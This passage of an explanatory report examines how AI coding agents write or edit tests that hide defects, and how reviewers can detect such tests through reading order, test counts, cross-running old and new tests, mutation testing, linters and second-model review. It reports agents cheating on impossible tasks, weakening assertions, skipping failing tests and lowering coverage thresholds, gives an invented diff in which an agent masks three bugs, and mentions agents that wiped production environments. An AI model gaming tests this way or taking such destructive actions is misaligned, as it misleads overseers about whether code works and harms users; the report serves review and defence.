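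When a developer corrects the sign six months later, the test fails. Because the test had passed on every pull request until then, a developer who doesn't know the pricing rules could reasonably suspect that the correction is wrong.

Reverting the discount fix makes CI pass but brings the overcharge back. It could also mislead the next person who suspects the discount, who will see in the project's history that someone already tried to fix it and had to undo the change. Correcting the test is the right choice here, but the developer needs a reason from outside the code, such as the shop's price list. Changing the test to accept either 90 or 110 would let the correction through, but the test would still pass if the overcharge returned.

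Another agent may have to make the decision. Making test files read-only stopped some agents from cheating in the experiments on impossible tasks, but it also protects wrong tests. An agent that can't edit the tests can't both correct the discount and pass them. Unless it can report the conflict and stop, it has a reason to restore the plus sign or write a special case for a price of 100.

Nobody seems to have measured how often developers revert a correct repair because a test like this fails, or how much time they lose. The study by Charoosaei and colleagues included no developers. They infer the extra difficulty from the test failing on the corrected code.

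*The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) is a first-hand account of the problems that misleading failures can cause. It describes a night of work on Zabriskie, a social app for live music fans. AI agents wrote almost all of the app's code and tests. One change corrected a statistics card to count only past shows the user had attended. The set-up for the test for this change added a shared test user to a show, and an unrelated test failed because it required that show to have exactly one attendee.

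This was one of several problems with shared test data and old database changes that night. Of 168 CI runs, 49 failed. Meiklejohn puts the direct cost of the failed and cancelled runs at about $60 and estimates that agents wasted around two million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on the failures. An agent would patch the visible symptom in one pull request, and then another pull request would fail for the same reason. No test had accepted a defect, so the account doesn't show how much waste fault-enforcing tests cause. But those tests put a developer in much the same position, with a correct change, a failing suite and a failure that points to the wrong place.

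A weak test causes none of this trouble, because it passes both before and after the correction. But it doesn't confirm the repair, and nothing prompts the developer to write a test that does. In the study, weak tests outnumbered fault-enforcing ones by about 2.5 to one in pandas and eight to one in Qiskit. If the developer corrects a fault-enforcing test, the project ends up better protected. Changing 110 to 90 makes the test fail if the plus sign ever comes back.

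### Incidents in production

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a defect harming users after an agent's test accepted it. The available evidence consists of anecdotes and of incidents with other causes.

The closest match is a blog post by James M, *When AI-generated tests pass but miss the bug*. It describes a medium-sized service in which a part with many tests returned wrong data in production without any error. The generated tests had repeated the assumptions of the code they were meant to check. One would expect this mechanism from the experiments, but the author gives only a first name and an initial, and an outsider can't verify the story. In *I Let an AI Agent Write 275 Tests*, Flores reports that he audited the tests an agent had written in one session and found weakened assertions and quietly lowered coverage thresholds, but this was not a production incident.

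Meiklejohn has documented failures in Zabriskie in much more detail, but most involve missing tests. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) counts 154 end-to-end tests by Claude, none of which submits a post, the app's main function. Eleven tests in a file named after posts mostly check that pages appear, so they could still pass if the submit button stopped working. The site did go down, but the cause was unrelated to posting. Claude had added a test-coverage tool to the production server, which then crashed on starting, and none of the tests covered that code.

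Another of his posts, *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026), describes a background job meant to mark a show as live when it starts. On launch day the job did nothing, because the production system lacked time-zone data and the program skipped every show without reporting an error. Five days later a mismatch between data types stopped it again, and it stayed broken for two days. He writes that the job had no test, monitoring or alert to reveal these failures. The effect on users was the same as if a test had accepted the failures, but here the team has to write a test instead of correcting one.

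The best-known accidents with coding agents are less closely related to this problem. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent can you undo what it did* reports that developers had to restore backups after an agent on the coding platform Replit caused damage, and that Amazon's Kiro wiped a production environment, which led to a 13-hour outage of one service in China. Amazon blamed user error and badly configured access controls. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together* mentions agents' bugs that took people weeks to find, and a security loophole that reached production after an agent made password resets easier. It gives these as reasons to test agents' code, not as examples of tests accepting a fault.

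The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. People who write up an outage usually explain what broke and how the team repaired it, and have less reason to mention a test that passed. To establish such a case, a researcher would need the original test, evidence that an agent wrote it, and the corrected program on which it fails. Public repositories often hold all three. The researcher could look for bug fixes that also change an expected value in a test written by an agent, then check the discussion to see whether the old value was wrong from the start.

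## How to find such tests in review

A reviewer can look for these tests in several ways, and the cheapest takes only a few minutes. An invented pull request for the shop shows what each way catches and misses. The issue says that shipping should be free for orders of 50 or more, where the limit used to be 60. An agent changes the shipping function, tidies the checkout and receipt code at the same time, and edits four tests:

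```diff
 def test_shipping_for_order_of_55():
-    assert shipping(55) == 5
+    assert shipping(55) == 0

 def test_shipping_at_the_limit():
-    assert shipping(60) == 0
+    assert shipping(50) == 5

 def test_checkout(client):
     response = client.post("/checkout", json=CART)
-    assert response.status_code == 200
+    assert response.status_code in (200, 500)

+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="known issue")
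 def test_receipt_shows_free_shipping():
     assert "Shipping: 0.00" in receipt(total=70)
```

CI is green. The new expectation for an order of 55 is legitimate, but each of the other three edits hides a defect that the agent has just introduced:

- The shipping function contains `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`, so an order of exactly 50 still pays 5.
- The checkout calculates shipping before it knows the total, so it crashes and the server answers 500.
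- The receipt leaves out the shipping line when the amount is zero.

### Read the tests before the code

The reviewer starts with the test changes and asks which requirement justifies each changed expectation. An order of 55 lies between the new limit and the old one, so the issue justifies changing 5 to 0. The issue also requires 0 for an order of exactly 50, so the 5 in the limit test is wrong. Nothing in the issue allows the checkout to fail. The skip refers to a "known issue" without giving its number, and the receipt test passed before this pull request.

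The limit test is the easiest to miss because it looks like a careful test of a boundary and is next to a legitimate edit of the same form. The reviewer will notice the error only by comparing the number in the test with the issue.

*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the order in which reviewers read the tests and the program affects what they find. In the experiment, 92 developers reviewed small Java changes that contained planted bugs. Those who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for those who saw the program first. Both groups found about the same share of the bugs in the program and took about the same time. However, the test-first group found only 8% of the maintainability problems in the program, such as misleading names, compared with 21% for the other group.

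The experiment supports reading the tests first when they are the main worry, but developers who did so still missed more than half of the bugs in them. It predates coding agents, so its percentages may not apply to agents' tests. Spadini and colleagues surveyed 103 developers and found that only 18% always or almost always started with the tests. Some said they followed the order in which the review tool listed the files.

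Some signs in a diff deserve a second look, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign in the test diff | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A removed assertion | nothing checks the result any more | the assertion is now in a helper function |
| A new skip or expected-failure marker | the agent switched off a failing test | the test doesn't apply to this platform |
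| "Error", "failed" or "could not" in accepted text | the test accepts or demands a failure | the test causes the failure deliberately |
| A list of status codes | the test accepts a server error | all the codes on the list mean success |
| An empty exception handler | the test ignores a crash | the handler only covers cleaning up afterwards |
| A comment such as "known issue" or "currently returns" | the agent saw a wrong result and kept it | an honest characterization test |

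A reviewer can search for most of these signs in seconds. In the example, a search would find the status list and the skip, but not `shipping(50) == 5`, which contains no suspicious word.

A reviewer who reads only the test diff will miss changes made elsewhere. A fixture, a CI setting or the command that starts the tests can switch off checks without altering any test, so the reviewer should check those too. A regenerated snapshot may be too long to read carefully. The diff also doesn't show tests that needed an update but didn't get one.

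### Compare the counts

Next, the reviewer compares the number of tests run, tests skipped, and assertions before and after the change. In the example, the CI summary changes from "40 passed" to "39 passed, 1 skipped", which reveals the skipped receipt test. The number of assertions stays the same because the agent replaced three assertions one for one and the skipped test still contains its own.

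Milanese and colleagues recommend checking whether a modified test still contains an assertion, which takes little effort and would catch a test that the agent had emptied. For pull requests that only add tests, they suggest checking which part of the class the new tests exercise, since even a long test file may not test the important methods.

Totals can mislead when added tests offset lost ones. If the agent had also added three tests, the summary would read "42 passed, 1 skipped" and look like progress. It is safer to compare the names of the tests that ran before and after the change, and to take both lists from CI, because a developer's laptop may have a database that CI lacks.

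Test counts can reveal problems that don't appear in the test diff, such as a missing dependency or a setting that excludes a whole browser. They also expose a leftover `test.only`, which makes Jest run only the marked test in a file and skip the rest. But they don't measure what a test accepts, so they miss both the loosened checkout test and the limit test that enforces a fault.

### Run the old tests on the new code

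An agent's edits can hide a failure only if the reviewer runs the edited tests. The old versions are still in the project's history, so the reviewer can restore them and run them on the new program. With the version-control system Git, the commands below do this, each in a fresh copy of the branch:

```sh
base=$(git merge-base main HEAD)
git restore --source=$base -- tests/   # copy 1: old tests, new code
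git restore --source=$base -- shop/    # copy 2: new tests, old code
```

In the first copy, three tests fail. The test for an order of 55 expects 5 but gets 0, which is the value the issue requires. The checkout test gets 500, and the receipt test doesn't find the shipping line. For each failure, the reviewer asks whether the requirement has changed or the program has broken.

The run gives no warning about the limit test. Its old assertion, `shipping(60) == 0`, still passes because 60 is also above the new limit. The defect affects only orders of exactly 50, which no old test covered.

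Existing tests often don't execute any of the code that an agent changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents. Existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects, but only 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines. A test run without failures is therefore weak evidence that a change is correct, especially in Python.

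Meta makes a similar comparison using tests written for each change. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe tools that look for tests that pass before a code change and fail after it. Over about six weeks in 2025, they reported 41 such failures to engineers. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production.

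About four in five of these reports were false alarms, even though filters and a human check had already removed the least promising ones. Engineers could dismiss a report of an intended change within minutes. Becker and colleagues found that describing the change in behaviour and asking engineers whether it is expected works better than showing them a test to debug. A reviewer can do the same in a comment: "The receipt for an order of 70 used to show 'Shipping: 0.00' and no longer does. Is that intended?"

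The comparison shows only what has changed. If the discount function had the wrong sign before the pull request and still has it afterwards, an old test that expects 110 will pass on both versions.

### Run the new tests on the old code

In the second copy, the new tests run on the program as it was before the change. A test of new behaviour should fail there. The test for an order of 55 does fail, because the old function returns 5 instead of 0.

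The limit test passes on the old code, which is a clue that it accepts the bug. The issue requires free shipping on an order of exactly 50, so a correct test of that order would fail before the change. But the sound test `shipping(49) == 5` also passes on both versions, so the reviewer still has to compare the number with the issue.

For a bug fix, at least one test should fail on the code before the fix and pass afterwards. Otherwise, the tests don't show that the fix had any effect. Reviewers usually have to run this check themselves. Goel and colleagues found that agents write most of their tests after the fix, and that few of those tests go from a failing run to a passing one.

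The check would reject a fair number of tests, even when the model has been given the bug's description and fix. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model with that information wrote a test for each of 29 real Python bugs. The tests detected 20 of the bugs and missed nine. The projects' own tests detected only five, but developers had not written them with those bugs in mind.

A test can fail before a repair, pass after it, and still be wrong. Suppose `discounted(100, 10)` should return 90 but returns 110, and an agent's attempted repair makes it return 95. The assertion `discounted(100, 10) == 95` fails before the repair and passes after it, even though 95 is also the wrong price.

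The check also gives a false signal when a pull request adds a new function. Suppose the shop introduces a fee of 2 per gift-wrapped item, and the agent writes this test:

```python
from shop import gift_wrap_fee

def test_gift_wrap_fee():
    assert gift_wrap_fee(3) is not None
```

Python can't import the function from the old code because the function doesn't exist there yet. The test therefore fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a good test would, even though it would accept any fee. The import is at the top of the file, so every other test in the file also fails on the old code, whatever it checks.

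The error message shows the difference. "Cannot import name 'gift_wrap_fee'" means only that the function was missing, while "assert 5 == 0" means the test found a wrong result. For similar reasons, Becker and colleagues treat undefined variables and "not implemented" errors as probable false alarms.

The reviewer can expose a weak test by giving the old code a stub function that has the right name and always returns 0. The weak test passes with this stub. A test that expects a fee of 6 for three items fails because the stub returns the wrong amount.

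### Break the feature on purpose

If the old code can't answer the question, the reviewer can damage the new code and see whether the tests notice. The tests must pass beforehand, and the reviewer should undo each change before making the next:

- Make the checkout raise an error on its first line. The checkout test stays green, so it can't detect a failed checkout.
- Remove the shipping line from every receipt. The suite stays green, because the only test that checks the line is the skipped one.
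- Make `shipping` return 5 for every order. The test for an order of 55 turns red, as it should.
- Make an order of exactly 50 ship free. The limit test turns red.

The red limit test looks like a success, but this last change was the correction that the program needed.

It is better to damage the code with a mistake that someone might really make, such as a wrong limit or a missing minus sign. Replacing a function with one that does nothing, as Raghavendra and colleagues did, is quick, but even an assertion like "is not null" can detect that.

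The table shows how the four edits fare. "Caught" means that the step gives the reviewer a reason to reject the edit.

| Edit | Reading with the issue | Counts | Old tests on new code | New tests on old code | Breaking the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 55 (legitimate) | justified | no change | fails, as the issue requires | fails, as it should | turns red |
| Checkout (loosened) | caught | missed | caught | missed | caught |
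| Receipt (skipped) | caught | caught | caught | listed as skipped | caught |
| Order at the limit (fault-enforcing) | caught | missed | missed | a clue | missed |

A reviewer who misses the checkout and receipt edits while reading can still catch them in another step. Only comparing the limit test with the issue shows whether that test is correct.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates the deliberate damage. *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) sets out the usual procedure, which works like this:

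1. Run all the tests on the unchanged program, and stop if any of them fails.
2. Let a tool produce many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus in place of a plus.
3. Run the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected (or "killed") that mutant.
4. Set aside equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input. No test can detect them.
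5. Calculate the score.

*Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) defines the score as

score = detected mutants / all non-equivalent mutants.

Mutation testing can give a meaningless perfect score if nobody first checks that the tests pass on the unmodified code. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) reports a run in which the tests seemed to detect all 119 mutants. Two tests were already failing before the tool changed anything, so every test run failed and the tool counted every mutant as detected.

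As an example, take the faulty discount function again, now with a rule that no discount can exceed 100%:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    if percent > 100:
        percent = 100
    return price + price * percent / 100
```

The table shows eight mutants and whether two tests detect them. Both tests use a price of 100 and a discount of 10%.

| Change to the program | Result | "Equals 110" | "Is not null" |
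|---|---|---|---|
| `price +` becomes `price -` | 90 | detected | missed |
| `*` becomes `/` | 100.1 | detected | missed |
| `/` becomes `*` | 100,100 | detected | missed |
| Divide by 101 instead of 100 | about 109.9 | detected | missed |
| `percent > 100` becomes `percent < 100` | 200 | detected | missed |
| Return nothing | null | detected | detected |
| `percent = 100` becomes `percent = 101` | 110 | missed | missed |
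| `percent > 100` becomes `percent >= 100` | 110 | equivalent | equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent to the original code because it differs only when the discount is exactly 100%, where it replaces 100 with 100. Of the other seven mutants, "is not null" detects one and scores 14%, so mutation testing shows that it is weak. "Equals 110" detects six and scores 86%, although 110 is the wrong price.

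The first mutant in the table is the correct program. "Equals 110" fails on it, and the tool counts this as a detected fault. The correct test, "equals 90", can't be scored because it fails on the unchanged program, which stops the analysis. If somebody corrects the sign first, "equals 90" detects the corresponding six mutants and scores 86%, the same as "equals 110" scores on the faulty program.

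Asking an agent to raise the mutation score can lead it to add another such test. The agent could add `assert discounted(100, 150) == 200`, which detects the one remaining mutant and brings the score to 100%. The suite would then contain two assertions that pass only if a discount raises the price.

A reviewer needs knowledge from outside the program to recognise a fault-enforcing test. It can come from a written requirement, a person who knows the intended result, or a reference implementation (another program known to give the right answers, such as the accountants' spreadsheet).

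Within that limit, mutation testing is useful. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that the test suites with the highest scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size, although the correlation between score and fault detection was weak. *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) compared four measures of test quality and found that a form of mutation testing revealed the most faults, but the benefit became significant only at fairly high levels of coverage.

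They also showed that a test suite's coverage can be quite different on a faulty program and on its corrected version. The same may be true of mutation scores, though they are equal in the discount example. A reviewer will therefore learn more from the list of missed mutants than from the percentage. In the example, the list shows that no test uses a discount above 100%.

### Meta's mutation-guided tests

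Large programs have too many possible mutants for anyone to examine. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool named ACH that makes relatively few mutants, all related to one concern, in this case privacy. A language model reads about an earlier privacy bug, writes similar bugs into a class, and then writes tests that pass on the current class and fail on the altered one.

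When run on 10,795 classes from Meta's Android apps, ACH generated 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests, and it used these to produce 571 new tests. In trials with the WhatsApp and Messenger teams, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that selected tests by coverage alone would have discarded nearly half of them.

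Equivalent mutants were common, and ACH uses another model to find them. This model was correct for 79% of the mutants it classified as equivalent, but it found only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

ACH has the blind spot described above. Its prompt calls the current class the "original correct class", and ACH keeps only tests that pass on that class. If the class already leaks private data, ACH can produce a test that requires the leak. Engineers reviewed the tests before merging them, but Foster and colleagues don't report how often an expected value was wrong.

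The newer tool described by Becker and colleagues uses mutants to examine a particular change. A model infers what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong, and the tool builds a faulty version of the old code for each. The tool then runs the tests that detect these versions on the real change. These tests failed on 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% for ACH tests written without seeing the change. Most of the failures were probably false alarms, but engineers can check a few failures per hundred changes.

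### Lint rules and required approval

A linter can check every pull request for some of the listed signs. For Jest, the rule `expect-expect` reports tests that contain no assertion, and `no-disabled-tests` reports skipped tests. Banik and colleagues recommend a CI check that flags new test files with no assertions.

Such rules raise false alarms for tests whose assertions are in helper functions, although a project can configure `expect-expect` to recognise its helpers. They are also easy to satisfy without checking anything, for example with `expect(true).toBe(true)`. An agent can disable a rule for one line with a comment, so a new comment of that kind is another sign to look for. No linter would flag the assertion `shipping(50) == 5`.

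A project can also require a particular person to approve changes to tests. On GitHub, a file named `CODEOWNERS` lists who is responsible for each folder, and a setting blocks the merge until one of those people approves. The rule should also cover CI settings, saved snapshots and the `CODEOWNERS` file itself, because changing any of them can have the same effect as changing a test.

According to repository studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), many pull requests by agents get no human review, and the people involved often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code independently.

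Moran found that agents changed tests in 49.6% of the pull requests that changed code, so a rule for the whole test folder would require approval for about half of them. People who have to approve that many changes may stop reading them. A small script could instead require approval only when a pull request removes or alters an existing assertion or adds a skip. This would cover all four edits to the shop's tests but not a pull request that only adds tests. The narrower rule would not have covered the limit test if the agent had written it as a new test, so additions still need an ordinary review.

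### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can read every diff, including those no person opens. There seem to be no published detection and false-alarm rates for models that review test edits in ordinary pull requests. Zhong and colleagues tested monitors for detecting cheating on impossible tasks, and other studies measure related judgements.

*TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a compiler and write their own tests, used two models to audit 1,393 runs. The models looked for weakened tests, tests that pass whatever the program does, tests that never use the requested feature, and patches that change nothing important. For five of the seven agents, they flagged at most 1.5% of the runs on which they reached a verdict. The figure was 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 17.0% for Qwen3-Coder. The audit shows that models can screen many runs cheaply, but the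 flagged runs are only suspected problems, and the rates don't show how many bad tests the models missed.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked a model's verdicts by running the code. The researchers had wrong solutions that existing tests accepted, and a model wrote new tests to reject them. A judge model then decided whether each new test would work. In the main comparison, it approved 42 tests, of which 26 rejected the wrong solution. The other 16 passed on both the correct solution and the wrong one, a weakness that running the tests exposes immediately.

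Models also raise false alarms. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge model rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests for the bug. For five patches, its output mentioned compilation errors, although the patches must have compiled to pass the tests. Many of the rejections may still have been justified, since a patch can pass such tests and be poor.

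High accuracy figures can mislead when nearly all cases have the same answer. The models used by Becker and colleagues were right more than 98% of the time when they dismissed a test failure as a false alarm. As the researchers point out, almost all the failures were false alarms, so a program that dismissed every one would also look accurate. The more useful result is that the models cut human review by about 70% and, as far as the researchers could tell, missed no real bugs.

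Asking the agent to check its own work finds less. Goel and colleagues had agents look for unneeded code in their own patches. About 66% of what the agents flagged was unneeded, but they found only 36% of all the unneeded code. Nobody has shown that the same rates apply to tests, but an agent that misread the issue when writing a test could easily misread it again when checking that test.

A second model is therefore most useful for choosing what to examine, while the reviewer runs the tests to settle any question a run can answer. For expected values, the reviewer should give the model the requirement without the program or the proposed answer, because models tend to follow the code they are shown. In the shop's case, the reviewer could give it the text of the issue and ask what shipping should cost for an order of exactly 50. If it answers 0, the reviewer has a reason to recheck `shipping(50)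 == 5` by reading the one sentence of the issue that settles it.
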